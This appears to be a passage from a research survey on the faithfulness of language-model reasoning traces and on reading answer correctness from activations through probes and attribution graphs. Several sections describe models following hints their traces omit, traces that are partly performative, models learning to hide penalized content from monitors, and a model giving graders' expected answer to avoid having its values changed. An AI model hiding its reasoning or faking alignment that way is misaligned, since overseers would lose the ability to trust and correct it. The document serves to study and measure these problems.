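- The model finds the factors by sound steps and relies on them, but writes them in a shorthand that nobody else can read. This trace is faithful and valid but not legible.

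Legibility is the only one of the three that a reader can judge quickly. Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching the model's decision process, and may then give people unwarranted confidence. Claude gave this kind of explanation when it said it had added 36 and 59 by the schoolbook method.

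Faithfulness also doesn't by itself make an answer likely to be true, since a trace may faithfully record a bad method. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measure how strongly each step of a trace, and the final answer, depends on the steps before it. They count this dependence as unfaithful when it goes beyond the earlier steps a reader would need to justify that step or answer. On mathematical problems and questions that combine several facts, the model was consistently less certain of answers with more unfaithful dependence, but the link with whether the answers were correct was weak or inconsistent.

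### Planted hints

Researchers can't look up what produced a model's answer, so they introduce a cause themselves and check whether the trace mentions it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, describe a typical version. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question and notes the model's answer. She then picks another option at random, say B, and repeats the question with a line at the top saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. The model always takes its most probable next word, so if it switches to B, the added line must be responsible. A second model then reads the trace and judges whether it acknowledges the professor's influence.

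Turpin and colleagues used such hints in 2023 to show that a model's answer could follow a cue that its trace never mentioned. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), Chen and colleagues repeated the test in 2025 on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason at length. They used six kinds of hint on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The two models also often followed a hint without mentioning it. Models trained this way do seem to mention hints more often than others. Chua and Evans found three of them substantially more faithful than comparable models without such training, though they tested only hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people.

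Zaman and Srivastava ran the test on three small models, with between 3 and 8 billion weights. Besides the professor, they tried a hint in the form of metadata and one in which black squares marked the suggested option. When a hint changed the answer, the trace left it out at least 80% of the time, and nearly always if the hint was metadata or black squares. (The judging model agreed with the researchers' own labels in 80% of cases, so the exact rates are rough.)

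They don't conclude that the traces are unfaithful, because a trace that omits the hint may be incomplete without being wrong about what it includes. A model's computation is spread over many components, and a readable account of it has to leave things out. Their best evidence is that the omitted hint often worked partly through the trace, by changing what the model wrote, which then changed its answer. For example, the professor's opinion might lead the model to dwell on points in favour of B. Some of the traces that the hint test had marked as unfaithful did affect the answer. In many settings, replacing the whole trace with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of these cases, and in one setting in 60% of them.

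Another of their arguments is weaker. They generated 128 traces for each question and asked how likely it was that at least one in a batch would mention the hint. With the professor hint and batches of 16, the likelihood was close to 90% for Google's Gemma-3-4B but below 50% for the other two models. They take this to suggest that much of the omission is due to compression. But if every trace had just a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, a batch of 16 would include at least one mention about 90% of the time, even though about seven in eight traces would omit it. With the metadata and black-squares hints, larger batches hardly raised the likelihood of a mention.

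Someone who wants to know if the process was sound has less need to decide whether the omission is unfaithful or incomplete. An expert witness may say nothing false about her methods and still leave out what the jury most needs to know, which is that the client's lawyer suggested her conclusion.

Hint tests are also becoming less useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that these tests work only on models that fall for the hints, and newer models do so less and less. They quote Anthropic's admission, in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no viable tests specifically for measuring whether reasoning was faithful.

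### Tampering with the trace or the model

If a model relies on its reasoning trace, damaging the trace should affect the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this on an assistant with 175 billion parameters in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They cut each trace short after every sentence in turn and had the model answer immediately. The trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems.

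The researchers also inserted mistakes into the traces. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% own at least four. When the researchers changed the 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%, found no such option and chose 4.67%, so it was plainly using what it had written. Two other tests checked whether traces helped for some other reason. A row of dots as long as a trace didn't improve accuracy, so the model wasn't just benefiting from extra time to compute. Rewording the traces left accuracy about the same, so the useful information probably wasn't in a code hidden in the phrasing.

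The model is from 2023, so its percentages are out of date, but the overall pattern has held up better. The trace mattered most on problems the model could hardly solve without it. Consistent with this, larger models of the period gave less faithful traces than smaller ones on most of the tasks.

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, object that deleting a sentence from a trace doesn't delete the knowledge behind it, which the model may still retrieve from its weights. So they edit the weights. Their method has four stages:

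1. The model writes a trace and answers, and the researchers split the trace into sentences.
2. For one sentence at a time, they train the model to find its content words less probable, adjusting only the parts of each layer that earlier research had linked to stored facts.
3. They check that the edited model still gives its old answers to 20 other questions and still does as well on MMLU.
4. They ask the original question again and make the model answer without writing anything first. If erasing any single sentence changes the answer, they count the trace as faithful.

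Tutek and colleagues applied this test to four small models and four sets of questions. The share of traces that counted as faithful ranged from 22% to 71%, depending on the model and the questions. The edits had few side effects. The models kept at least 95% of their other answers on average, and their MMLU scores hardly changed. The researchers treat the figures as lower bounds, because an edit can fail to erase the knowledge, and because a model with two ways of reaching an answer can lose one and still reach it by the other. But they could use only questions that the model answered the same way with and without a trace, so the test doesn't cover cases in which writing the trace changed the answer, where it had the most obvious effect.

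In the same study, people rated from 1 to 5 how well individual steps supported the answer. Their ratings correlated only weakly (0.15) with how much erasing a step lowered the probability of that answer. Excluding steps whose erasure made the answer more probable raised the correlation to 0.27. So a reader who looks for the step that best supports the answer will often pick one that the model hardly depended on.

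Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, reach a similar result by a different method. They stop a trace at each step, have the model finish it 50 times, and record how often it arrives at the original answer. If the share jumps after a step, that step mattered. In one trace on a geometry problem, the model twice writes that it may have made a mistake. The first doubt, about how it had set up the problem, changed nothing, but the second, about the coordinates of point A, uncovered a sign error and raised the share from about 52% to about 94%. A reader could not tell from the wording which doubt would matter.

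Other language models, asked to pick out the important steps, did better than a baseline that used only how common such steps were, but fell well short of the highest accuracy that measurement noise would allow. A model trained for this task came close to that limit on traces that ended in wrong answers, but recovered only a small part of the available signal on traces that ended in right answers.

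This measure of importance can miss steps that the model uses. If the model is certain to write a step sooner or later, writing it can't raise the share, even if the answer depends on it completely. Some of the steps that Du and colleagues class as uninformative may therefore be essential ones that the model was certain to write.

### Predicting the next answer

Mayne and colleagues reason that if an explanation correctly describes what a model's answer depended on, reading it should make people better at predicting the model's answers to similar questions.

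In their main experiment, a model reads a description of a patient, says whether the patient has heart disease, and explains why. A second model, the predictor, sees the patient and the answer but not the explanation. It has to guess what the first model will say about another patient, who differs in one or two respects, such as age. Then it sees the explanation and guesses again. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

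(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the predictor is right 75% of the time without the explanation and 82% with it, the explanation raises accuracy by 7 of a possible 25 percentage points, a score of 28%.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. The second case in each pair came from real data. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with scores from 11% to 37%, and results were similar when the predictors saw reasoning traces instead of the explanations that models write for users. A model that sometimes answers the same question differently can't score 100%, but this inconsistency accounts for less than half of the shortfall in the two models they checked for it. Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar experiment with people as well as models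 making the predictions, reported in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Mayne and colleagues describe those findings as positive too.

The averages include some bad cases. For the stronger models, 6% to 9% of explanations left all five predictors with the wrong guess. In one of these, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It let the car continue straight, explaining that it would avoid taking active measures because the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Explanations were least useful for moral dilemmas like this one, with an average score of 6%, and most useful for predicting diabetes, with 43%.

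A good score might also have little to do with self-knowledge, since any sensible explanation of an answer could help a predictor. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Scores fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points. GPT-5 models, for instance, scored 36% with their own explanations and 32% with other models'. The researchers stress that scores were higher with the models' own explanations in every model family, which is some evidence that models have access to facts about themselves that outsiders lack. But explanations from a model without that access provided about nine tenths of the benefit.

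Even a perfect score would show only that readers can predict the model's answers. For example, someone who learns that a model calls every patient over 60 ill can predict its answers very well, but also has a reason not to trust them.

### When the task requires writing

The algebra problems in the 2023 experiments suggest that traces deserve more trust when the model needs them to solve the problem. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of operations in sequence before producing each word. Nwadike and colleagues argue that a problem which needs a longer chain of operations, of a length that isn't known in advance, can't in general be solved in a single pass, so the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Du and colleagues cite Emmons and colleagues (2025) for the observation that reasoning tends to be faithful if the model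 needs it to do the task. On such a task, the trace is more likely to contain the steps the model used to reach its answer.

Much of what models write in their reasoning traces isn't needed to reach the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, and tracked each trace in three ways. They used a probe to predict the model's eventual answer from its activations. They interrupted the model with a prompt that forced it to answer at once. They also used a third model, which saw only the text so far, to identify which answer the trace had reached, if any.

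On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answers were often correct from the start, long before the text indicated an answer. When asked what people meant by "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe had predicted the final answer with more than 90% confidence before the model wrote a word. On the harder GPQA questions, all three methods were inaccurate at first and improved together. The researchers measure how differently the accuracy curves rise, with zero meaning that the text keeps pace with the activations. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.42 on MMLU and 0.01 on GPQA. GPT-OSS scored 0.44 and 0.23, so its traces were partly for show even on the hard questions.

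Boppana and colleagues call the early-settled traces performative, which seems a little harsh. A person who is nearly sure of an answer and checks the alternatives before committing to it isn't putting on an act just because she keeps her first answer. But on MMLU the checking added very little. When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, it kept 97% of its accuracy and produced 68% less text. A reader who took the length and care of such a trace as a sign of how much work went into the answer would be mistaken.

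Signs of hesitation were more trustworthy. Boppana and colleagues counted the places where DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or had a sudden realisation. There were 2 in every 100 steps when the probe's confidence was high throughout and 4.5 in every 100 otherwise, so hesitation sometimes appeared in the text when the probe detected no doubt inside the model. They also found no consistent order between a change of mind in the text and a change in the activations.

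Du and colleagues found that a small Qwen3 model with its reasoning mode on was more likely than not to reach the right answer at every step, from first to last, in 61% of its responses, compared with 24% with the mode off. They infer that the model has in effect solved these problems before it begins. But they measured its chances at the first step by letting it go on to write a full trace, so the result doesn't show that it already had the answer. Someone who is good at long division will probably get the right answer too, but still needs to work it out on paper. Forcing the model to answer immediately, as Boppana and colleagues did, is the better test of whether it settles its answer early.

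### What developers disclose

The range of tasks that require a trace depends on the model, and it is shrinking. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI said its GPT-6 Astra model, released in September 2026, could do a greatly expanded set of tasks without any trace. OpenAI also said that the model's traces were substantially less useful for monitoring it than those of earlier models. Journalists have suggested that the model passes text through some of its layers repeatedly, which would let it do more of its reasoning before writing anything, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Google DeepMind said that its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its traces remained legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

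Davies and Bearman want developers to report regularly on five things: whether outsiders can see the raw traces and relevant architectural details, how readable the traces are, how faithful they are, how much harmful behaviour a system that reads them misses, and how much reading them helps that system. They reviewed disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to the middle of October 2026. At least one company had reported each item, but none had reported all five. The disclosures are voluntary and rely largely on the companies' private tests, which outsiders can't repeat without the raw traces and can't easily compare.

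A user deciding how far to rely on a trace needs, but doesn't have, a faithfulness score for questions like her own. A model's faithfulness score is an average over the tasks the developer chose, and the results above vary a lot between easy and hard questions, and between diabetes and moral dilemmas.

### Accurate reports and grounded ones

A model's account of itself can also be true by coincidence. Suppose a man thinks sensible people choose washing machines mainly by how quiet they are, so he says that he does too, and he happens to be right. His report is accurate, but the way he chooses didn't cause him to make it. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) calls a report grounded if it arises from the process it describes, and reserves the word "introspection" for reports that are both accurate and grounded.

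To study the difference, the researchers needed a model whose real preferences they knew but nobody could guess by common sense. They trained Qwen3-32B to choose between products on behalf of 100 fictitious characters. One character, Gregor Samsa, buys washing machines according to fixed random weights on noise, price and three other attributes. The training data included only the choices, not the weights. The researchers then asked the model to state the weights in a separate conversation, so that it couldn't work them out from its earlier choices.

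The model learned to make good choices before it learned to describe accurately how it made them. Early in training, the preferences revealed by its choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its stated weights correlated at only 0.25 with its actual choices. Later these figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to describe itself. Smaller models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, also learned to choose well, but their reports were worse than random.

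Atkinson and colleagues then tested whether they could identify the accurate reporters without reading the reports. They prepared 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair chose equally well, but only one reported accurately. For each model, they estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns. On a scale where identical patterns score 1, the accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the others 0.08. One would expect this difference if an accurate reporter draws on the same stored preferences for both tasks.

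The result is promising because it could, in principle, support a self-report that nobody can check against behaviour, but it comes from a very artificial setting. The researchers also built every accurate reporter on the later stage of the original model and every inaccurate one on the earlier stage, so the measure may partly reflect that difference.

In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to whole reasoning traces. They used traces already labelled faithful or unfaithful to train a classifier to tell the two apart from how a model's activations change as it writes. Across five sets of questions, the classifier averaged about 75% for one model and 74% for another, on a measure where guessing gives 50%. A language model that read only the text of the first model's traces averaged 57.5%. The text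 alone was thus a poor guide to whether a trace was faithful, and the activations were a better but still unreliable one. The classifier also can't be more trustworthy than the labels it learned from.

### Rewarding traces for looking good

A developer can reward a model for its answers alone, or also for how good its reasoning looks. The second policy may be better for the engineer with the bridge design. If it leads the model to write arguments whose steps hold up, she has more that she can check.

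Training that rewards impressive reasoning traces can destroy their value to the councillor as evidence. Suppose that, before this training, a model writes an impressive trace 90% of the time when it uses a sound method and 30% of the time when it uses a shortcut. If the two methods are equally likely, an impressive trace should raise her confidence that the method was sound from 50% to 75%. Now suppose that, after the training, sound methods come with an impressive trace 99% of the time and shortcuts 90% of the time. The same trace should then raise her confidence only to 52%. As in Brewer's market for demeanour, the reward has made the traces more impressive on average but nearly useless as a sign of how the model reached its answers.

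Penalizing particular content in a trace during training can also make the trace less reliable. Davies and Bearman warn that a model may learn to leave the content out and go on doing whatever it described. Rewarding a model for passing a faithfulness test carries a similar risk. Zaman and Srivastava worry that developers will train models to mention hints, which would improve their test scores without making the rest of their traces more faithful. Liu and colleagues have developed training methods that improve faithfulness, as they measure it, without reducing accuracy. That may be real progress, but confirming it would require a test that was not used in the training.

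Training only on answers avoids this problem but doesn't specifically reward the model for writing informative traces. Boppana and colleagues suggest that this is why traces tend to be relevant and mostly true, which helps the model get answers right, but often are long-winded and don't show when the model settled on its answer.

Discreditable reasoning in a trace is more convincing than impressive reasoning, provided that training hasn't rewarded confessions. Suppose a model in training believes one answer is right but can tell that its graders expect another. In its trace, it reasons that giving the expected answer would stop training from changing its values. It then seems to dismiss this thought, but gives the expected answer anyway.

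Anyone who saw only the answer would take it for the model's opinion. The trace shows that the model says something other than what it believes, which evidence about how it forms its beliefs could not show. The trace is less clear about why. In it, the model sets aside its reason for giving the expected answer and then gives that answer anyway, so either the reason still influences the model or the answer has another cause that doesn't appear in the trace.

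## Can the correctness of an answer be read from a model's internal activity?

Researchers who try to read correctness from a language model's activations run into the same two problems as a teacher who judges a pupil's answers by his expression. After hearing him answer hundreds of questions, she may learn to tell when he is guessing, and can then doubt his next answer even if she doesn't know the right one. But she learnt to read his expression on questions whose answers she did know, and he looks the same when he is sure of a wrong answer as when he is right.

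### Building a probe for correctness

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built a probe that works before the model has written anything:

1. They put thousands of trivia questions to a model and recorded its activations at the end of each question.
2. They let the model answer and marked each answer right or wrong.
3. They averaged the activations for the questions it got right and, separately, for those it got wrong. The line from the second average to the first is the "correctness direction".
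4. They scored new questions by how far along this line their activations lay.
5. They compared the scores with the model's actual answers, both on fresh trivia and on other subjects.

If μ₁ is the average for right answers, μ₀ the average for wrong ones and m the point halfway between them, an activation h scores

(h − m) · (μ₁ − μ₀) / |μ₁ − μ₀|.

The score is positive when h is closer to μ₁ than to μ₀. Researchers usually judge such scores by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

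The researchers tried this on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On trivia, a classifier given only the text of the question did slightly better than the probe, so on familiar subjects the probe may have been detecting little more than which questions are hard. On new subjects, the probe beat the alternatives, which included asking the model how confident it was. Its lead over the best alternative was 0.10 to 0.22 on the birth years of notable people and 0.05 to 0.18 on which country a city is in.

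*LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used activations from slightly later, at the first token (word or piece of a word) of the answer. Its classifier predicted with about 75% accuracy whether the answer was correct. Much of that accuracy was possible without the activations, since always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 63% of the time on trivia and 62% on MMLU (exam questions) across the six models. For Gemma 2 9B on trivia, the classifier was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for always guessing "correct".

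Reading the activations also did not always predict correctness better than asking the model how confident it was. When Llama 3 8B rated its confidence in its own trivia answers, the ratings had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.65 for the classifier that read its activations. A second classifier, which used the word predictions implied by each layer, reached 0.79. For the older Llama 2 13B, the ratings were barely better than chance (0.51), while the second classifier reached 0.85.

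A probe can also help predict whether a model's code will work just by detecting the length of the prompt, since longer programming tasks tend to be harder. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.66 for prompt length alone. A probe on the activations reached 0.88 after a correction that removed the linear effect of length.

Predicting success from the question is harder when the model will reason at length before it answers, probably because much of what decides the answer hasn't happened yet. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports results for GPT-OSS-20B set to reason thoroughly. A linear probe, which looks for a single direction as Moreno Cencerrado's does, had an AUROC of only 0.64, and a small neural network had 0.76.

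### Knowing that the reasoning is on track

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues followed the signal through a model's reasoning in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (October 2026). They trained a tiny model, with 3 million parameters, on a game in which the player combines six numbers by arithmetic to reach a target and can go back after a wrong step. For example, given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, the player can multiply 10 by 50 and subtract 75.

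Early in a trace, probes predicted well above chance whether the final answer would be right. By the end their AUROC was about 0.94, though by then much of the search is also written out. Other probes predicted whether the target was still within reach, which is easy to mislabel by hand. The paper says that starting with 6 × 75 = 450 is a dead end in the game above, but the target can still be reached, since 50 ÷ 10 × 3 + 10 = 25 and 450 − 25 = 425. The error may be only in the text, since the researchers generated their data with a program.

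They then tried, without success, to make the model reason better by pushing its activations along the correctness directions. In the best of the main tests, the push corrected 5 of 256 answers and made 3 correct ones wrong. In another, it corrected 3 and made 7 wrong.

A detector can work without controlling what it detects, just as a barometer predicts storms without causing them. But the failure does matter for answers nobody can check. If the signal helped the model get answers right, there would be some reason to expect it wherever the model is right. A signal that only accompanies correct answers on the training questions might not accompany them elsewhere. The experiment leaves both possibilities open, because the model might use the information in a way that a push in one direction doesn't affect.

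### How researchers make an attribution graph

A probe computes a score from one set of activations, whereas an attribution graph traces how activations affected one another as the model produced a particular word.

Each layer of a typical language model has two parts. Attention carries information from one word to another, and a feed-forward network then transforms the numbers for each word separately. These numbers are hard to interpret because each usually helps represent many unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a substitute, called a transcoder, for every feed-forward network. It learns to turn the same inputs into nearly the same outputs, but uses a very large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features represent something recognisable, such as multiplication.

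Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the next step in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*. They run the model on a text with the transcoders in place, then hold fixed the attention pattern and the rescaling of numbers between layers. The remaining effects of one feature on another involve only multiplication and addition, so the researchers can calculate exactly how much each cause contributes to a given result. For example, if an earlier feature has an activity of 2 and contributes 1.5 per unit to a later feature with an activity of 4, it accounts for 3 of the 4. The researchers work backwards from the output word and keep the largest contributions, which form a network of input words, features and possible output words, joined by arrows of different strengths. This network describes the model with the transcoders in place, and it describes the original model only to the extent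 that the two work alike.

### Circuit-based Reasoning Verification

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier, rather than inspection by eye, to assess the shape of such a graph. The method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification, makes one graph for each step in a reasoning trace and discards the weaker connections. It then reduces the graph to measurements such as how many features are active, how strongly, in which layers, how densely they connect and how certain the model's next-word prediction is. The classifier learns which measurements go with mistakes by training on steps labelled right or wrong.

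The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B on three kinds of problem. Two were artificial sets, one of long expressions in true-or-false logic and one of arithmetic with many brackets, and a program could label every step in both. The third was GSM8K, a set of school word problems, where a larger model labelled the steps and people reviewed a substantial share of the labels.

The method reached an AUROC of 0.92 on arithmetic, compared with 0.76 for the best method that used only the model's output probabilities and 0.54 for ordinary probes on the activations. It scored 0.76 on logic, against 0.59 for the best alternative, and 0.70 on word problems, against 0.63. The method is far too slow for routine use, and its developers don't propose it for that.

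These scores don't mean that a step the classifier doesn't flag is 92% or 76% likely to be right. In the logic problems, only 0.2% of steps were wrong. To catch 95% of those, the classifier would also have to flag 79% of the correct ones. Out of 10,000 steps, it would flag 19 of the 20 mistakes and about 7,900 correct steps. An unflagged step would have about a 1 in 2,080 chance of being wrong, compared with 1 in 500 for an unexamined step. That is a real improvement, but only 21% of correct steps would go unflagged.

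The graphs also helped the researchers repair mistakes. Asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model added 5 and 9 to get 14, then multiplied by 7 too early and finished with 105. The classifier flagged the second step. The graph for that step contained an unusually active feature in the last layer that the researchers associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero and ran the step again, the model added 14 and 7 and reached the right answer, 147. They repaired another error by strengthening a feature that had been too weak.

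Two repairs don't establish how often this would work, but they are better evidence about causes than a classifier's score. They also succeeded where pushing the small model along its correctness directions had failed, possibly because mistakes have particular causes, like multiplying too early, rather than a general lack of correctness that a push could fix. Even without the final answer, anyone who knows the rule about brackets can see why multiplying at that point was wrong.

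### From checked questions to unchecked ones

All of these detectors learnt from answers that somebody had marked right or wrong. A user who applies one to questions whose answers nobody can mark assumes that the signs of error are the same there. Zhao and colleagues checked this assumption by training the classifier on one kind of problem and testing it on another. The table gives the AUROC in each case.

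| Classifier learnt from | Tested on logic | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| Word problems | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Best method without graphs | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

A classifier trained on logic problems did worse than guessing when tested on word problems. One trained on arithmetic also did badly on word problems, even though these are largely arithmetic told as stories. Zhao and colleagues conclude that different kinds of reasoning go wrong in structurally different ways. A classifier trained on all three did well, but it had seen marked examples of every kind of problem in the test, so this result doesn't help with questions whose answers can't be checked.

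Guo and colleagues found more uniform signs in models that answer questions with the help of documents found by search. On three sets of questions, the graphs behind correct answers had longer chains of influence and more connections, while those behind wrong answers were shallower and depended more on a few central points. However, all three sets require the model to combine facts from several passages, so the result only shows that the signs carry over between similar tasks. A model that carefully worked through a document containing a false claim would presumably also produce a deep, well-connected graph.

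Probes trained on factual questions generalize better. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes for the truth of simple statements also worked on pairs of statements joined by "and" and, less well, by "or". Moreno Cencerrado's correctness direction, found on trivia, also worked on other factual subjects and even on questions like "What is 5 plus 2?" But it was close to useless on GSM8K, and using more trivia to find the direction didn't help.

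How well a probe recognises true statements may depend more on the number of steps they involve than on their subject. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes to recognise true statements, then made the statements gradually harder. A probe trained only on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" recognised true statements about which country a city is in with an AUROC of 0.96, but it did much worse on calculations with two operations, and worse again with three. A probe trained on calculations with two operations still stayed below 0.65 on those with three.

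The same thing happened with counting. On statements such as "exactly two of these five cities are in Germany", a probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. So the activations did contain information about whether the longer statements were true, but finding it required labelled examples of those statements, which the people who need the probe don't have.

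This evidence comes from models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge each statement without writing anything. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found their signal strongest in the largest model they tried, and later models may do better. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report one encouraging case from a larger model in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They trained a probe only on statements that one number is larger than another, then used it to tell harmless computer scripts from malicious ones. The probe scored 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B but only 0.67 with the 8B version.

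### Looking for truth without labels

It would be better to find a signal of truth without any marked answers. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way, which they called contrast-consistent search. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, set it out before criticising it. Take a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and write it twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". Record the activations for both and remove the average difference between texts ending in "Yes" and in "No". Then train a probe to give each version a probability of being true. Nobody tells the probe which answers are correct. Its training only penalises it for incoherence, by the amount

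[p(Yes) − (1 − p(No))]² + min{p(Yes), p(No)}².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when at least one of them is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9, which contradict each other, give 1.45. The hope was that few things in a model besides its knowledge would have this structure.

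Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can achieve zero penalty by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. Suppose a probe gives "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 whenever the question has an even number of letters, and does the reverse when the number is odd. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the penalty is zero, just as it would be for a probe that identifies the correct answers with certainty. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) still says that the probe's output can be interpreted as the model's internal estimate of the truth, but the theorem shows that coherent probabilities alone don't justify this interpretation.

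The proof doesn't establish which probe the training will find, so Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments. They took film reviews, asked whether each was positive or negative, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of the prompt. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, label-free methods did no better than chance at classifying the reviews, and many of the probes perfectly predicted which word was there. In a more realistic version, the prompt mentioned what an expert called Alice thought of the review, and the methods learnt her opinion. The activations still reflected whether the review was positive, but less prominently.

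The method also needed some labels. It sorts answers into two groups but doesn't identify which group is the true one, so Burns and colleagues used the known answers to decide. If the sorting is 90% correct, checking just three answers and going with the majority will identify the true group about 97% of the time. But establishing that the sorting is 90% correct, or that it has anything to do with truth, requires checking more answers.

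Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann raised a different objection, to probes that do learn from labels. They found, as Poulis and colleagues report, that classifiers Azaria and Mitchell built to recognise true statements failed on the negations of those statements. Poulis and colleagues saw the same failure in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B. A probe that was nearly perfect on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" had an AUROC of about zero on statements like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", because it consistently ranked the true ones below the false ones. A probe that detected only whether the city and country match would produce this result. From the middle layers onwards, the probe classified both kinds of statement correctly. The objection therefore applies more to the choice of layer than to whether a signal exists, but the researchers needed labelled negations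 to find out which layers to avoid.

Later label-free methods have the weakness that Farquhar and colleagues identified. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that searches for labels that are consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. To show its limits, the researchers defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than chance because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem matched this preference.

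That failure is harmless, because no method could have guessed the rule. Canavan and colleagues tested more worrying cases. When the prompt said that some character agreed with one of two solutions to a maths problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5. When the task was to identify which public claims by politicians and others were accurate, nearly all the methods sorted the claims more by political leaning than by accuracy. Several were also about as confident on political value judgments as on maths. Combining several probes or adding some easy labelled examples only partly helped. The researchers warn that such failures could go unnoticed on real tasks without known answers.

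### Why a confident mistake can look like knowledge

On a simple question, such as which country Paris is in, the model's answer is true, the model is confident of it, the subject is familiar from training, and most people would say the same. A probe trained on such questions could be tracking any of these four properties, or a mixture. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that models tended to answer "I don't know" when their probe's score was low, which suggests that the probe at least partly tracks confidence.

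Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, looked for errors that these signals would not distinguish from correct answers. A model with no information about a person may invent a birthplace. But a model may also give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because it has a strong and mostly accurate association between him and the city. The same association produces the right answer when the question is where his career took off.

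To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers stopped information about the subject from reaching the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. An error counted as associated if the predictions changed more than they did on average for correct answers. On Llama 3 8B, the best probe told correct answers from unassociated errors with an AUROC of 0.93, but from associated errors with only 0.69. The probability the model gave its answer and the subject's popularity, measured by visits to its Wikipedia page, had AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.87 for unassociated errors. For associated errors they had 0.49 and 0.48, which is no better than guessing.

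The way the researchers chose the associated errors made some similarity to correct answers inevitable. But they also disturbed other parts of the computation and found that these, too, mattered about equally for correct answers and associated errors. They conclude that the activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something, and only incidentally whether what it recalls is true.

Associated errors are most common on well-known subjects, where a user would least expect them. They made up 14% of answers and 29% of errors on the best-known subjects, compared with about 1% of errors on the least-known. They may also make up a growing share of all errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) observes that, as models admit uncertainty more readily, the errors that remain are mostly confident ones.

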